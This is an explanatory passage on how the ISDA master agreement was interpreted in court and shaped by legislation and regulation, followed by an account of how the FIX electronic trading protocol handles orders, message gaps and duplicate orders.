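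In March 2023, more than thirteen years after the termination, Justice Melissa Crane ruled for AG Financial in a trial without a jury. The contract did not require AG Financial to base its loss on market prices, and she considered its method reasonable given how badly the market was working at the time.

The founders partly got what they wanted, because the judge did not substitute her own valuation. But she still had to hear a full trial, with experts on both sides, about whether the valuation was reasonable. The flexible standard protected the party that did the calculation but did little to prevent the lawsuit. AG Financial might have had a harder time under the 2002 agreement, which has a stricter rule on outside information, but the unwilling dealers would not have bid under that version either.

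### ISDA defends its text

ISDA was not a party to the swaps in *Lomas*, but it took part in the case as an intervener, an outsider whom the court allows to present arguments. At the first trial it submitted evidence from its general counsel, David Geen, as well as written and oral arguments. On appeal it offered to pay its own costs and asked not to have to pay anyone else's as long as it acted reasonably.

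ISDA agreed with Firth Rixson that no implied time limit applied, and with LBIE's administrators that the debt survived the end of the swap. This makes it hard to accuse ISDA of simply backing whichever party looked more like its members. It did have an interest in the outcome, however, because many of its members had relied on the reading it defended. Geen said that ISDA was "delighted, but not surprised" after the Court of Appeal accepted its position on essentially every significant point.

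ISDA has continued to address courts about its documents. Its web page on the judgment, *Lomas v JB Firth Rixson and Others* (2012), also lists a brief and a letter that ISDA filed in *Kahle v. Cargill* in 2022 and 2023.

Judges have their own reason to give the ISDA text the same meaning for everyone who uses it. When courts interpret an ordinary contract, they can consider the circumstances in which the parties made it. Suppose a manufacturer and a bank both knew, when they signed, that the manufacturer could not survive more than six months without the bank's payments. If the two had drafted the contract themselves, this might influence how a judge read a vague clause in it. But thousands of other firms use the ISDA text, and most know nothing about this manufacturer. If its circumstances changed the meaning of the text, those firms could no longer be sure what their own contracts meant.

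Hildyard therefore gives the wording even more weight than usual, and the background of a particular deal much less. He assumes the drafters chose the words carefully, with advice from users. He also wants to avoid narrow readings, because the same form has to work for banks, manufacturers and public bodies in very different trades. Two parties can still write a special rule for themselves in the schedule.

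This approach gives ISDA a good deal of influence over how courts read its text. ISDA publishes a user's guide to each version of the agreement, and Hildyard considers these guides admissible and useful as evidence of meaning. He also draws on expert evidence that Jeffrey Golden, one of the principal drafters of the 1992 version, gave in an American case between Lehman and Intel. But ISDA cannot control what courts decide, and Briggs reached a conclusion that it found "surprising" even after hearing its arguments in 2010. The market had to operate under that decision for more than a year until the appeal.

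### The turn to arbitration

Biggins (2012) calls this problem interpretative interference. It arises when a court's final interpretation contradicts the standard-setter's own, with serious consequences for the market. The standard-setter may have had no chance to influence the court's interpretation.

ISDA had long tried to limit the danger by steering disputes towards judges who know derivatives. The printed agreement provides for either English or New York law, and ISDA's guidance strongly recommends the courts of England or the federal courts in Manhattan. Biggins calls this "targeted touchdown" because it brings disputes under private, international rules into courts in a few chosen places. But English courts and a federal court in Manhattan still reached conflicting decisions in *Lomas* and *Metavante*.

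Parties can also choose arbitration, where they agree to accept a ruling from one or more private arbitrators, usually with very limited rights of appeal. They can pick specialists, and the ruling is often easier to enforce than a foreign court judgment because most countries have signed the 1958 New York Convention on recognising arbitral rulings. Arbitration is especially useful when a dealer's counterparty keeps its assets in a country that doesn't readily enforce English or American judgments.

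P.R.I.M.E. Finance (Panel of Recognised International Market Experts in Finance) opened in The Hague in January 2012 with a panel of experts in complex financial disputes. Golden was one of its founders, and ISDA supported the project. In 2013 ISDA also published an Arbitration Guide, which it updated in 2018, with model clauses that parties can add to a master agreement. The clauses cover several arbitration bodies and seats, so firms can choose among them without drafting their own wording.

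It is hard to tell how much firms use these arbitration options, because most arbitrations are confidential, and so are most of the schedules that would show whether a contract has an arbitration clause. P.R.I.M.E. Finance seems to have handled few derivatives cases. The large Lehman disputes described here all went to court, but that is only weak evidence about demand for arbitration, because Lehman's counterparties had signed their contracts before P.R.I.M.E. Finance or the guide existed.

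Confidentiality also makes it harder to settle the meaning of a standard contract. If an arbitrator had decided Firth Rixson's case in private, the decision would have resolved the dispute between the two sides, but other firms with the same clause would have learned little from it. The next arbitrator could have decided differently, with no Court of Appeal to resolve the conflict. Publishing awards would help, although the parties might then lose one of their reasons for choosing arbitration.

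### Why a private regime still needs state courts

Biggins doubts that arbitration alone can keep derivatives disputes out of the courts. He finds it paradoxical that ISDA's members built an elaborate set of legal documents and then tried to keep judges from interpreting them. The documents are valuable largely because a state will enforce them against someone who refuses to pay.

Annelise Riles's fieldwork at a Japanese bank, which Biggins discusses, shows how firms can resolve disagreements without suing. The bank's collateral document set out formal procedures for going to court, but traders and back-office staff preferred to settle disagreements informally through payments of collateral. Riles calls collateral a self-help mechanism. A company that holds a bank's cash as collateral can take what it is owed, and the bank has to sue if it objects.

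But collateral works this way only if the company can keep the money when the bank goes bankrupt. The bank's administrator may demand it back for the other creditors, who never agreed to the swap or to its dispute clause. Insolvency law determines whether that demand succeeds, so the swap's parties cannot settle this between themselves. Riles herself describes collateral as an "artifact" of national law, even though firms use it to get around parts of that law.

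The same limit explains much of the conflict between *Lomas* and *Metavante*. Parties can choose an arbitrator and the law that governs their contract, but they generally can't choose which country's insolvency rules will apply if a counterparty fails, and those rules can override the contract. The principals of two AI agents would be in the same position if one principal went bankrupt with promises outstanding. ISDA could argue for its reading of section 2(a)(iii) before Peck or the Court of Appeal, but it had to persuade legislators to change the insolvency rules.

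## How legislators and regulators support and change the contract

### Why netting needed a statute

ISDA's documents conflicted with a basic aim of bankruptcy law, which is to keep a failed firm's assets together while a court decides whether the business can survive. Under Chapter 11, the American procedure for reorganising a company, the firm is not allowed to repay its creditors immediately. Roe explains in *The Derivatives Market's Payment Priorities as Financial Crisis Accelerator* (2011) that this lets the firm reorganise before creditors' demands for cash break up the business. ISDA's members instead wanted to end their trades at once, sell any collateral and settle on a single sum.

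Suppose a dealer has several swaps with a manufacturer that enters Chapter 11, and the law has no special rule for derivatives. An automatic stay, which freezes creditors' attempts to collect, would stop the dealer from selling the manufacturer's collateral. The dealer probably could not use the bankruptcy as grounds to end the swaps either, so the manufacturer could spend months choosing which swaps to keep, holding on to those that favoured it and rejecting the rest. The court might even make the dealer return collateral that it received shortly before the filing, because the transfer favoured the dealer over other creditors.

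A steel supplier can bear this delay more easily than a swap dealer, because the sum it is owed stays the same. On a $100 million swap with four years to run, a move of one percentage point in interest rates changes the value by about $3.5 million. The dealer can't safely hedge against this while it waits, because if it buys a replacement swap and the manufacturer then decides to keep the original, the dealer will have two swaps.

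The US Congress gave swaps an exemption from these rules in 1990. Mark Brickell, then chair of ISDA, told the association that he sat in the White House Rose Garden as President George H. W. Bush signed the first netting legislation. Jeffrey Golden describes what followed as a "world bankruptcy law tour". People warned him that bankruptcy was among the slowest areas of law to change and that he would not live to see it change.

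In 1996 ISDA published a Model Netting Act, a template that any legislature could adapt. Passing a netting law still took much local work in Japan. Domestic banks already had a standard agreement, but it did not cover close-out netting, and American and British banks insisted on ISDA's form. Akihiro Wani and Akira Watanabe, a lawyer and a banker, helped translate the form, worked through successive drafts of a legal opinion and lobbied the government. Japan passed its netting law in 1998, with support from the Bank of Japan. *Transnational Legal Ordering and Regulatory Conflict* (Buxbaum, 2016) puts the number of countries with netting legislation at more than forty.

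Like bankruptcy, gambling law was a threat to the contract. In many countries courts will not enforce a bet, and a swap can look like one because each side gains or loses according to a number that neither controls. According to Karremans in *The ISDA and the containment of financial regulation in Europe*, one of ISDA's main aims when it lobbied governments in the 1990s was to keep derivatives outside gambling law.

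### What a legal opinion does for a bank

A London bank that has an English-law contract with a Korean insurer can't tell from reading a statute whether a court in Seoul would apply that statute to the contract. The bank needs a legal opinion, in which a local law firm examines the master agreement and explains whether the country's courts would enforce close-out netting against an insolvent counterparty. ISDA obtained its first set of these opinions in 1990, covering nine countries.

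ISDA commissions one legal opinion for each country and shares it with its members, so that banks don't each pay for much the same research. Carolyn Jackson, who ran ISDA in the mid-1990s, considers these opinions one of the main reasons the association is still viable.

The opinions also discourage parties from changing the standard text. A law firm assesses ISDA's printed wording, usually only for certain kinds of counterparty, because insurers and local authorities often have their own insolvency rules. If two parties rewrite the close-out clause, the opinion may no longer apply to their contract. The bank would then have to pay for a new opinion or treat the contract as if netting did not work.

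### The capital incentive

Treating a contract that way became expensive in the mid-1990s. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors that sets common standards for banks, had agreed in 1988 that a bank's capital should be at least 8% of its risk-weighted assets. Capital means shareholders' money and similar funds that absorb losses, and risk weighting makes assets count for less when the borrower is safer. According to ISDA, the Committee began to recognise netting in the calculation for derivatives at the end of 1995.

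The three trades from the earlier netting example, worth $10 million, $3 million and minus $8 million to a bank, show the effect. The Basel rules also added an allowance for how much the bank's exposure might grow, which for these trades might come to $2 million. Netting reduced this allowance too, but only partly. If *A* is the full allowance and *n* is the net value of the trades divided by the total value of those in the bank's favour, the reduced allowance was 0.4*A* + 0.6*nA*. Here *n* is 5/13, which gives about $1.26 million. A company that owed money on derivatives carried a weight of 50%.

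| Millions of dollars | Without netting | With netting |
|---|---:|---:|
| Current exposure | 13.00 | 5.00 |
| Allowance for future growth | 2.00 | 1.26 |
| Total exposure | 15.00 | 6.26 |
| After the 50% weight | 7.50 | 3.13 |
| Capital at 8% | 0.60 | 0.25 |

Netting saves the bank about $350,000 of capital on this one counterparty. With 1,000 similar counterparties it would save $350 million, which it could use to support other business.

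To claim the saving, a bank needed written legal opinions that netting would be enforceable under every relevant country's law, and ISDA's members already had many of these. Habib Motani, a lawyer who worked on the 1992 agreement, calls the Basel decision the catalyst for more firms to adopt standard documents. He says standard terms had seemed alien to many of them, but they were ready to set their concerns aside once money was at stake.

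ISDA's membership figures fit his account. The association gained about 23 members a year between 1992 and 1995, and about 45 a year over the next three years. But firms can use the form without joining ISDA, and the market was growing quickly anyway, so the figures can't show how much of the growth came from the capital rule.

The Committee also used the incentive to influence the contract's terms. It gave no credit for netting if a contract had a "walkaway" clause, which lets the solvent party pay nothing to a defaulting party that is owed money. First Method, the walkaway option in the 1992 agreement, therefore became costly for banks several years before ISDA removed it, and no regulator had to ban it.

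### Were swaps legal in the United States?

American dealers had the more basic worry that their swaps might be unenforceable. Under the Commodity Exchange Act, a futures contract was unenforceable unless it traded on an exchange, and nobody was sure whether a swap was a kind of futures contract. If a court decided that it was, a company that owed $1.5 million a year on its swap could argue that it owed nothing.

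For some years, regulators and Congress dealt with this by making exceptions. Rauterberg and Verstein note that the CFTC gave most swaps a safe harbour in 1989, and that Congress gave the agency a general power to exempt them in 1992. But an agency that can grant an exemption may also be able to narrow it. In May 1998 the CFTC, then under Brooksley Born, issued a concept release, a document an agency uses to seek comments before it proposes any rules. Rick Grove, who had recently become ISDA's chief executive, recalls that one of its questions was whether OTC derivatives were futures, and says that this cast a shadow over the entire market.

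The release changed no rule, but Grove had reason for alarm because a party that wanted to escape a losing swap could now point out that the responsible regulator was unsure of the contract's status. The Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission publicly opposed the CFTC's inquiry, and in October 1998 Congress temporarily barred the agency from making new rules on swaps. Grove testified several times in the House and Senate. While at ISDA, Jackson had already visited Washington at least once a week to explain derivatives to congressional staff.

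The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000 settled the question in ISDA's favour. It allowed sophisticated parties to trade swaps off exchanges and exempted those swaps from most of the Commodity Exchange Act. It also overrode state gambling laws that might have made the swaps unenforceable.

Rauterberg and Verstein quote a lawyer's claim that ISDA wrote the 262-page bill and that two senators quietly inserted it into an 11,000-page budget bill. They take ISDA's role in the Act as support for their view that the government chose to regulate through a private body. They also cite Frank Partnoy, a law professor, who argues that Congress could rely on ISDA's standards because they already dominated the market. Another reading is that an industry group wrote itself an exemption. The evidence about who drafted the bill fits both readings, because a legislature might pass the same text whether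 it trusted the industry's expertise or gave in to its lobbying.

### Public rules return

After the 2008 crisis, governments were less willing to leave the market to ISDA. In a later article, Born called deregulation a major cause of the crisis. In the opening chapter of *Governing the World's Biggest Market*, Irene Spagna argues that American and British policymakers had let derivatives grow largely unchecked, partly by supporting self-regulation through bodies such as ISDA.

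Leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, met in Pittsburgh in September 2009 and made three commitments on OTC derivatives. Standardised contracts would go through clearing houses by the end of 2012 and, where appropriate, trade on exchanges or electronic platforms. Firms would report these trades to central databases that supervisors could inspect. Derivatives that bypassed clearing houses would carry higher capital requirements. The United States wrote such rules into the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and the European Union adopted its own regulation in 2012.

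ISDA supported some regulation and resisted some. In October 2008, six weeks after Lehman failed, it told the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that it favoured the global use of clearing houses. Karremans read about thirty documents in which ISDA commented on European proposals between 2009 and August 2018. He scored its statements on whether Europe should make rules centrally, how strict the rules should be and whether they should cover the whole market. ISDA supported central rule-making, which would give traders one set of rules instead of many. It was ambiguous about strictness, and it tried to keep parts of the market outside the rules. Karremans acknowledges that his method misses anything ISDA and officials said to each other in private.

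Regulators decided that firms should give each other initial margin on trades too unusual for a clearing house to handle. This is collateral to cover how far a trade's value might move while the solvent party replaces it after a default. Firms could use a standard schedule to calculate the amount, but Eric Litvack, then a member of ISDA's board, thought the schedule would have been punitively expensive. In June 2013, the board agreed to develop a common model instead. ISDA had the model, which most firms would use, ready when the law began requiring the largest firms to post margin in September 2016.

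National legislators could not easily regulate this market alone. Buxbaum reports that at the end of 2015, less than 24% of dealers' outstanding credit default swaps, by notional amount, were with a counterparty in the dealer's own country. Yet she found that countries had agreed on broad goals but had not adopted the same detailed rules, partly because each wanted to protect its own market and attract business to it.

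### Giving up the right to leave at once

Netting laws protected the right to terminate so well that regulators came to see that right as a danger. When a large bank fails, the authorities may now use a procedure called resolution instead of liquidating it. They might transfer its healthy business to a buyer over a weekend, or write down its debts and keep it open. If thousands of counterparties terminate their trades on Monday morning, much less of the bank is left to rescue. Those counterparties also have to buy new hedges and sell collateral all at once, which can move prices in ways that hurt other firms.

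Most of Lehman's counterparties in London had terminated their trades after it failed. Legislators therefore wrote resolution stays into their new laws. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, a counterparty generally may not terminate because a bank has entered resolution until 5 p.m. on the next business day. If the authorities move the bank's trades with that counterparty to a sound firm before then, the counterparty loses the right to terminate on that ground.

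These laws left two gaps. First, an American stay might not bind a court in another country. A fund in Singapore with an English-law contract could ask an English court to let it terminate at once, and nobody knew how the court would rule. Second, an American parent company might enter ordinary bankruptcy instead of resolution, while its subsidiaries stayed solvent. The parent often guarantees its subsidiaries' swaps, and under the master agreement a guarantor's bankruptcy lets the counterparty terminate. Congress had exempted derivatives in 1990, so the bankruptcy court would not stop the termination.

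In November 2013, the Bank of England and authorities in the United States, Germany and Switzerland asked ISDA to close these gaps by contract. ISDA published its Resolution Stay Protocol a year later, and eighteen of the largest dealers signed it. They did so through the adherence mechanism that ISDA had built for the euro, but this time each firm gave up a right by signing.

Suppose the company in the earlier example has its swap with the London subsidiary of an American bank, and the parent guarantees it. Under the protocol's terms, a failure would unfold roughly as follows:

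1. The parent files for bankruptcy on Friday evening, while the London subsidiary remains solvent.
2. The company may not terminate because of the parent's bankruptcy for about two days, or until the end of the next business day if that is later.
3. If a sound firm takes over the parent's guarantee in that time, or the bankruptcy court gives the guarantee sufficient protection, the company loses the right to terminate on this ground.
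4. If the subsidiary misses a payment, the company can still terminate, because the protocol suspends only the rights that come from the failure itself.

In November 2015, ISDA replaced this text with a Universal Resolution Stay Protocol, which twenty-one large banks signed. The new protocol also covered repos and securities lending. The first had left these contracts out, which would have weakened it, because a lender that could still sell a bank's bonds overnight might bring the bank down even if every swap stayed in place.

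Asset managers did not want to join the first protocol, and they had little say in it. They argued that they could not lawfully sign it voluntarily, because they owed a duty to their clients and signing would give up the clients' right to leave a failing bank. Some said that if governments wanted to remove that right, they should do so by law or regulation and take responsibility for it.

This objection seems strong, because the protocol was a much better deal for dealers than for funds. A dealer that gives up its right against other dealers gets the same protection if it fails. A pension fund will never enter bank resolution, so it gives up the right and gets nothing specific in return. It may benefit from a calmer market, but it would do so even if it alone refused to sign.

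Regulators responded by putting the obligation on the banks. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority adopted a rule in November 2015, and the Federal Reserve adopted one in September 2017 for the largest American banking groups and the American operations of large foreign ones. Two other American agencies issued matching rules. A bank under the American rules could not make new trades with a client unless their contracts contained the stay terms. The requirement took effect in January 2019 for trades between large banks, in July 2019 for trades with most other financial firms, and in January 2020 for trades with everyone else.

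A fund could refuse, but it would then have had trouble trading with almost any large dealer. In July 2018, ISDA published a US Resolution Stay Protocol for these clients, which was narrower than the version the big banks had signed. Firms could instead amend their contracts one by one. However, the rules let the protocol include some protections for counterparties that a separate amendment could not, so regulators in effect rewarded firms that used ISDA's text.

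The asset managers lost the right, but they got the regulation that some of them had asked for and no longer had to explain to clients why they had volunteered to give the right up. American regulators could now use an adherence protocol to change contracts under English law with firms they did not supervise.

### Do the exemptions make crises worse?

Roe would go much further than a stay of a day or two. He objects that derivatives counterparties can seize and sell collateral, net their gains and losses, terminate their contracts and keep payments they received just before the bankruptcy, although most other secured creditors can't. He regards this as a subsidy because the firm's other creditors bear losses that the counterparties avoid, which came to $4.8 million in the netting example.

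The subsidy also affects how firms borrow. Suppose a bank can raise $100 million either through an ordinary loan secured on bonds or through a repo, in which it sells the same bonds and promises to buy them back the next day. If the bank fails, the ordinary lender may have to wait months for its money, while the repo lender can sell the bonds immediately. The repo lender will therefore accept a lower interest rate and has less reason to ask whether the bank is sound. The bank borrows more through repos, and if it shows signs of trouble, its lenders can all decline to renew at once.

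This is why Roe thinks the exemptions made the crisis worse. If Congress repealed them, counterparties would have to take the risk of a partner's failure more seriously, which he argues would make another collapse like those of AIG, Bear Stearns and Lehman less likely. Harvard Law School's *Bankruptcy rule exceptions exacerbated financial crisis, says Roe* reports his complaint that the Dodd-Frank Act, at 848 pages, was still too short because it left the exemptions in place.

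The best reply to Roe is that if a dealer can neither terminate nor hedge a frozen swap for six months, one firm's failure may cause other firms to fail. This argument supports some exemptions better than others. A dealer needs to know quickly whether its trades still exist, but it doesn't obviously need to keep a suspicious payment it received the week before the failure.

*Should Derivatives Be Privileged in Bankruptcy?* models a firm that borrows money and hedges with derivatives. Giving the derivatives counterparty priority makes hedging cheaper, but the firm's lenders then face larger losses and charge more for their loans. In the model, the derivatives market can bear this risk more efficiently than the lenders can, so priority is worthwhile only if it lets counterparties net enough trades against one another. Two dealers with thousands of offsetting trades can meet that condition more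 easily than a manufacturer with a single swap, but the American exemption covers both.

### Private rules, public rules and the space between

Looking at the same history, Rauterberg and Verstein instead see real merits in private regulation, above all that it gave firms in many countries the same terms when no government could have. They worry that new public rules may break up this uniformity, and Buxbaum's findings about national divergence suggest that their worry was reasonable.

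Rauterberg and Verstein also think the word "unregulated" leads to bad reforms, since almost any new rule looks better than none. Their example is the Office of Thrift Supervision, the American agency that oversaw Washington Mutual and parts of AIG before the crisis. Nobody claimed those firms had been unregulated. Congress abolished the agency and moved its work to other regulators. They want people to judge ISDA's record the same way, as regulation that may have been poor and should be compared with the alternatives.

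But they also see structural weaknesses. Firms write ISDA's documents to make their own trading easier, not because they earn much from the documents themselves. This keeps the documents cheap for everyone else, but it gives those firms a conflict of interest whenever a clause affects the value of their trades.

Other scholars doubt that private and public rules can be separated at all. Biggins and Scott (2012), in *Public-Private Relations in a Transnational Private Regulatory Regime*, describe ISDA as seeking "public incorporation of private norms within national legislation" (quoted in Buxbaum). New York's insurance law refers to ISDA by name, and the American Bankruptcy Code defines a swap partly by reference to a master agreement. Karremans adds that ISDA's authority always depended on public enforcement. Regulators in turn depended on ISDA, for instance for the market expertise to decide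 which derivatives a clearing house could handle.

This account fits the evidence best, but it doesn't mean the two sides were equally powerful or the result was fair. Karremans observes that ISDA could easily persuade governments when few voters were interested in derivatives, but had much more difficulty after Lehman's collapse. In the dispute over resolution stays, regulators could compel banks, and dealers had ISDA to represent them. The pension funds whose rights were at stake had less influence than either group. A bankrupt firm's suppliers and ordinary lenders were not represented in ISDA's negotiations over netting.

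## The FIX protocol for electronic trading

FIX needed much less from governments than ISDA, which needed legislators' help because its contracts have to be enforceable against a bankrupt firm's creditors. A common message format works as soon as two firms' computers can read it, so FIX's designers mainly had to persuade other firms to use it.

### From one link to an industry standard

In the early 1990s, investors still placed most share orders by telephone. A few brokers and exchanges had electronic systems, but each worked differently. In *The story of the FIX trading protocol*, Kaye recalls that an asset manager who wanted to trade electronically with five brokers needed five systems, sometimes with separate networks and screens. Asset managers typically had up to 100 brokers to choose from. Connecting 100 managers to 100 brokers, each with its own format, would have required 10,000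 interfaces. With a common format, each of the 200 firms would have needed only one interface.

The asset manager Fidelity Investments and the investment bank Salomon Brothers, which had also helped to found ISDA, began working together on the protocol in 1992, according to Markets Media's *FIX Phenomenon*. They first wanted to connect Fidelity's newly electronic trading desk to Salomon's, according to Markets Media's *James Leman, FIX Pioneer, Dies at 72* (2018). Chris Morstatt, one of the Salomon developers, says it took years to convince people that they could trust a computer with a trade instead of talking on the phone.

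*Brief History of the FIX Protocol*, by the software vendor Rapid Addition, gives the protocol's original name as SBX, for Salomon Brothers Exchange. The two firms changed the name after inviting Goldman Sachs, Putnam and Robert Fleming to join. Salomon's competitors would probably have been reluctant to adopt a standard named after it, much as the swap dealers had resisted a contract that looked like another dealer's form.

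Sources disagree about when FIX became public. Markets Media's *FIX Trading Community Celebrates 30 Years* (2024) dates the first public version, 2.7, to 1994. An introduction by the FIX Trading Community gives the public release as "by 1995", and WatersTechnology's *Jim Leman* dates a pilot to 1993 and live use to 1995. Some of these dates may refer to the published text and others to its use in real trading.

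### Pressure from the customers

Many brokers and exchanges would have preferred to keep their own formats, because a common format would make it easier for customers to leave. Brennan Carley, who worked at the electronic broker Instinet at the time, told Markets Media that a customer who had programmed its systems for one broker was less likely to switch to another.

But the brokers' customers wanted FIX. Carley recalls that Fidelity and another large asset manager, Twentieth Century, told their brokers they wanted to use it. WatersTechnology's *Fidelity, State Street, Others Use Clout To Push Protocol* describes Fidelity and State Street as among the first investment managers on a committee to develop the common format. A broker that refused risked losing these customers' orders, and the commissions on them, to a broker that agreed.

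FIX spread partly because the firms that paid for the service could demand it. ISDA's founders were dealers trading with one another, so they had no such customer to make demands of them. Carley also points out that FIX had no entrenched standard to displace, only a "babble of protocols". Large buyers might have had more trouble getting FIX adopted if most brokers had already shared a format.

A committee of users first controlled the protocol. WatersTechnology's *Effort To Proselytize FIX In Europe Begins In Earnest* lists Salomon, Fidelity, Morgan Stanley, CS First Boston and PaineWebber among its American members. The protocol later passed to FIX Protocol Limited, a company known in the industry as the FIX Trading Community. According to FIX Trading Community's *Corporate Governance*, a special trust owns the company's assets, and the trust deed requires the protocol to remain open and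 royalty-free forever. ISDA's founders incorporated partly for a similar reason.

### Who can change the protocol

FIX Trading Community has more than 300 member firms, including asset managers, brokers, exchanges and software companies. The leaders of its committees sit on a Global Steering Committee, which sets the yearly strategy and, according to FIX Trading Community, reports to the company's board. A separate Global Technical Committee approves changes to the protocol.

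A change to FIX usually starts when firms need to communicate something that no existing field suits. A working group writes a proposal, called a gap analysis. FIX Trading Community lists several of these with deadlines for public comment and dates for committee votes. If the technical committee approves a proposal, it becomes a numbered extension pack. Each pack builds on all the earlier ones, and the newest combined version is called FIX Latest. FIX Trading Community also publishes recommended practices, which explain how to use existing fields. According to its *Recommended Practices/Guidelines Process*, working groups write these, and the technical committee and the members review them before publication.

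FIX doesn't depend on legislation, but legislation shapes what goes into it. From the summer of 2015, members of the FIX Trading Community worked through trading scenarios to find out what extra data firms would have to exchange under MiFID II, a European Union law on financial markets. The technical committee then approved the new fields, as FF News' *FIX Trading Community Announces Enhancements to the FIX Protocol* reports. The FIX Trading Community says it avoids advocacy and concentrates on making regulation work, whereas ISDA might have lobbied over whether the law should exist.

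Nobody has to adopt the latest version of FIX. Borsa Italiana (2017) still specified FIX 4.2, a version from 2000, for its derivatives platform. Like the 1992 master agreement, an old version of FIX can stay in use for a long time if it works well enough and a firm's counterparties still accept it.

### One order, message by message

Suppose an asset manager wants to buy 10,000 shares in a company with the ticker ABC, and will pay at most $50 a share. Its computer sends the broker a new order. Each field in the message is a number, called a tag, followed by an equals sign and a value. Tag 35 gives the message type, so people in the industry often call a new order "35=D".

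| Field | Meaning in this order |
|---|---|
| 35=D | This is a new order for one security |
| 49=FUND | The asset manager is the sender |
| 56=BROKER | The broker is the recipient |
| 34=104 | This is message 104 from the manager in this session |
| 11=A1 | The manager's own reference for the order is A1 |
| 55=ABC | The security is ABC |
| 54=1 | The manager wants to buy |
| 38=10000 | The quantity is 10,000 shares |
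| 40=2 | The order has a price limit |
| 44=50 | The limit is $50 |

The message also carries the time, the protocol version, its own length and a checksum, which is a number the sender calculates from the rest of the message. If the broker's computer calculates a different checksum, some of the data has changed on the way, and the computer ignores the message.

The broker answers with an execution report (35=8). Brokers use this message to acknowledge or reject orders as well as to report trades. Tag 150 gives the reason for the report, and tag 39 gives the order's current state.

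In the example, the broker first acknowledges the order. It then buys 6,000 shares at $49.90 and, a little later, the other 4,000 at $50. The manager receives three execution reports:

| Field | Acknowledgement | First purchase | Second purchase |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reason for the report (150) | 0, new | F, trade | F, trade |
| State of the order (39) | 0, new | 1, partly filled | 2, filled |
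| Shares in this trade (32) | 0 | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Price of this trade (31) | none | $49.90 | $50.00 |
| Total bought so far (14) | 0 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
| Shares still to buy (151) | 10,000 | 4,000 | 0 |
| Average price (6) | none | $49.90 | $49.94 |

While an order is active, the shares bought so far plus the shares still to buy should equal the number ordered. The manager's computer can therefore check each report against the original order without a person reading it.

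The definitions also have to cover requests that have been received but not yet processed. Suppose the manager asks to cancel the order after the first purchase. The broker may reply that the cancellation is pending, which means only that the broker has received the request. FIX Trading Community (2023) warns in capital letters in its order specification that this does not mean the order has been cancelled. The broker may still buy the remaining 4,000 shares before processing the request. If it does, and the manager has meanwhile ordered 4,000 shares from someone else, the manager will end up with 14,000.

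### When message 105 goes missing

The computer at each end numbers the messages it sends, starting from 1, and tracks the number it should receive next. FIX assumes that messages normally arrive, so it doesn't require a receipt for each one. A jump in the numbers shows that a message is missing. FIX Trading Community's *Technical Specification* (2020) sets out how to recover from a gap.

Suppose the broker has processed message 104 and is waiting for 105, but the next message to arrive is 107. Message 105 was a heartbeat, a short message that shows the connection is still working. Message 106 was an order for 5,000 shares in another company, and 107 is a request to cancel that order. Recovery could go as follows:

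1. The broker's computer stores message 107 without acting on it.
2. It sends a resend request (35=2) for messages 105 to 106.
3. The manager's computer does not repeat the heartbeat, because an old heartbeat is useless. Instead it sends a gap-fill message, which moves the broker's count on to 106.
4. It sends the order again as message 106, with the original time and a flag (43=Y) to mark it as a possible duplicate.
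5. The broker's computer processes the order and then the cancellation in message 107.

If the broker had acted on message 107 first, it would have found no order to cancel. It would then have received the order and bought shares that the manager no longer wanted.

The manager could also decide not to repeat the order, perhaps because the price had moved. Its gap-fill message would then skip both 105 and 106. The broker could have asked for everything from 105 onwards by putting 0 as the last number in its request, and then the broker would not have needed to store 107.

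Heartbeats help to reveal a lost message when trading is quiet. If the manager's order is lost and the manager sends nothing else, the broker cannot tell that it is missing until another numbered message arrives. Heartbeats are numbered too, so the next one will reveal the gap, perhaps thirty seconds later.

People can still disagree about what these rules require. In *Gap fill processing and new messages*, a thread on FIX's online forum, a user describes a system that was waiting for message 100 when 105 arrived. It asked for the missing messages, but 106 arrived before they did. The user's software vendor thought the other firm had broken the protocol by sending 106 during the recovery, and the user disagreed. The 2020 specification seems to support the user, since it has the receiver queue newer messages while it waits for the missing ones.

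### Sending the same order twice

The message numbers do not prevent every duplicate order. Suppose the broker received the original order for 10,000 shares of ABC, but the broker's acknowledgement never reached the manager's trading software. The software may then send the order again. The second order is a new message with a new number, so the broker's computer will find no gap or repetition in the numbers.

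FIX has another flag (97=Y) for this case, which means the sender may have sent the order before. The broker should then look for the manager's reference, A1. If it already has an order with that reference, it reports the order's status and does not buy again. Otherwise, it treats the order as new.

This works only if the trading software on both sides uses the fields properly. If the manager's software leaves out the flag and creates a new reference, A2, the broker receives two valid orders and may buy 20,000 shares. FIX's message count does not show that the manager wanted only 10,000.

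A similar accident can happen when two firms reconnect after a failure. They may agree to restart message numbering from 1, but if only one firm has set up its system to do this, a broker could fill orders beyond the intended quantity, according to FIX.

### Who pays for the extra shares?

FIX determines the format of the manager's order, not its legal effect. According to FIX Trading Community, FIX trade reports replace only the calls brokers used to make to report trades, and "do not replace the end-of-day confirm", the formal record of the trade. Whether a manager has to accept and pay for 20,000 shares depends on its agreement with the broker, the rules of the exchange or other trading venue, and securities law.

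Suppose the broker bought the extra 10,000 shares at $50 and their price has since fallen to $48, a loss of $20,000. The two firms' operations staff would normally try to resolve the problem first. If the broker reported a purchase that never happened, it can correct or cancel the report. If the manager doesn't recognise a purchase, it can reject the report with a "don't know trade" message (35=Q). But this only notifies the broker of the objection. It doesn't reverse the purchase, so somebody still has to pay for the shares.

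If the two sides can't agree, their client agreement governs the dispute. It would typically specify when the broker may rely on an electronic order and which court or arbitrator has jurisdiction. The message logs would be important evidence, because they would show whether the manager set the duplicate flag and whether the broker checked it.

The seller of the shares isn't part of this dispute, because it sold them on an exchange in good faith and isn't a party to the client agreement. To undo the sale, the manager or the broker has to ask the exchange, whose rules determine when it may cancel a mistaken trade. A regulator may investigate whether either firm had adequate controls, but a fine would not by itself settle which of them bears the $20,000 loss.

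Some passages in the FIX specification come close to assigning liability. For example, a firm that receives a resend request "assumes responsibility" for its decision to repeat a message or leave it out. This wording would bind the firm contractually only if its agreement with the other side adopted it. Even if the agreement didn't, a judge might consider the wording as evidence of how a competent firm behaves.

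FIX does not appear to have an equivalent of ISDA's Determinations Committees, and it probably does not need one. Unlike a credit event, a duplicate order is usually a question of what two firms' computers did, and a ruling on it need not affect anyone else.

### Local dialects

Two firms that both use FIX may still be unable to trade with each other on the first attempt, because the standard leaves many choices open. Each firm records its choices in a document called the rules of engagement. This might give the session hours, the time between heartbeats and how long to wait before resending an unacknowledged order. It also lists any custom fields the firm has added.

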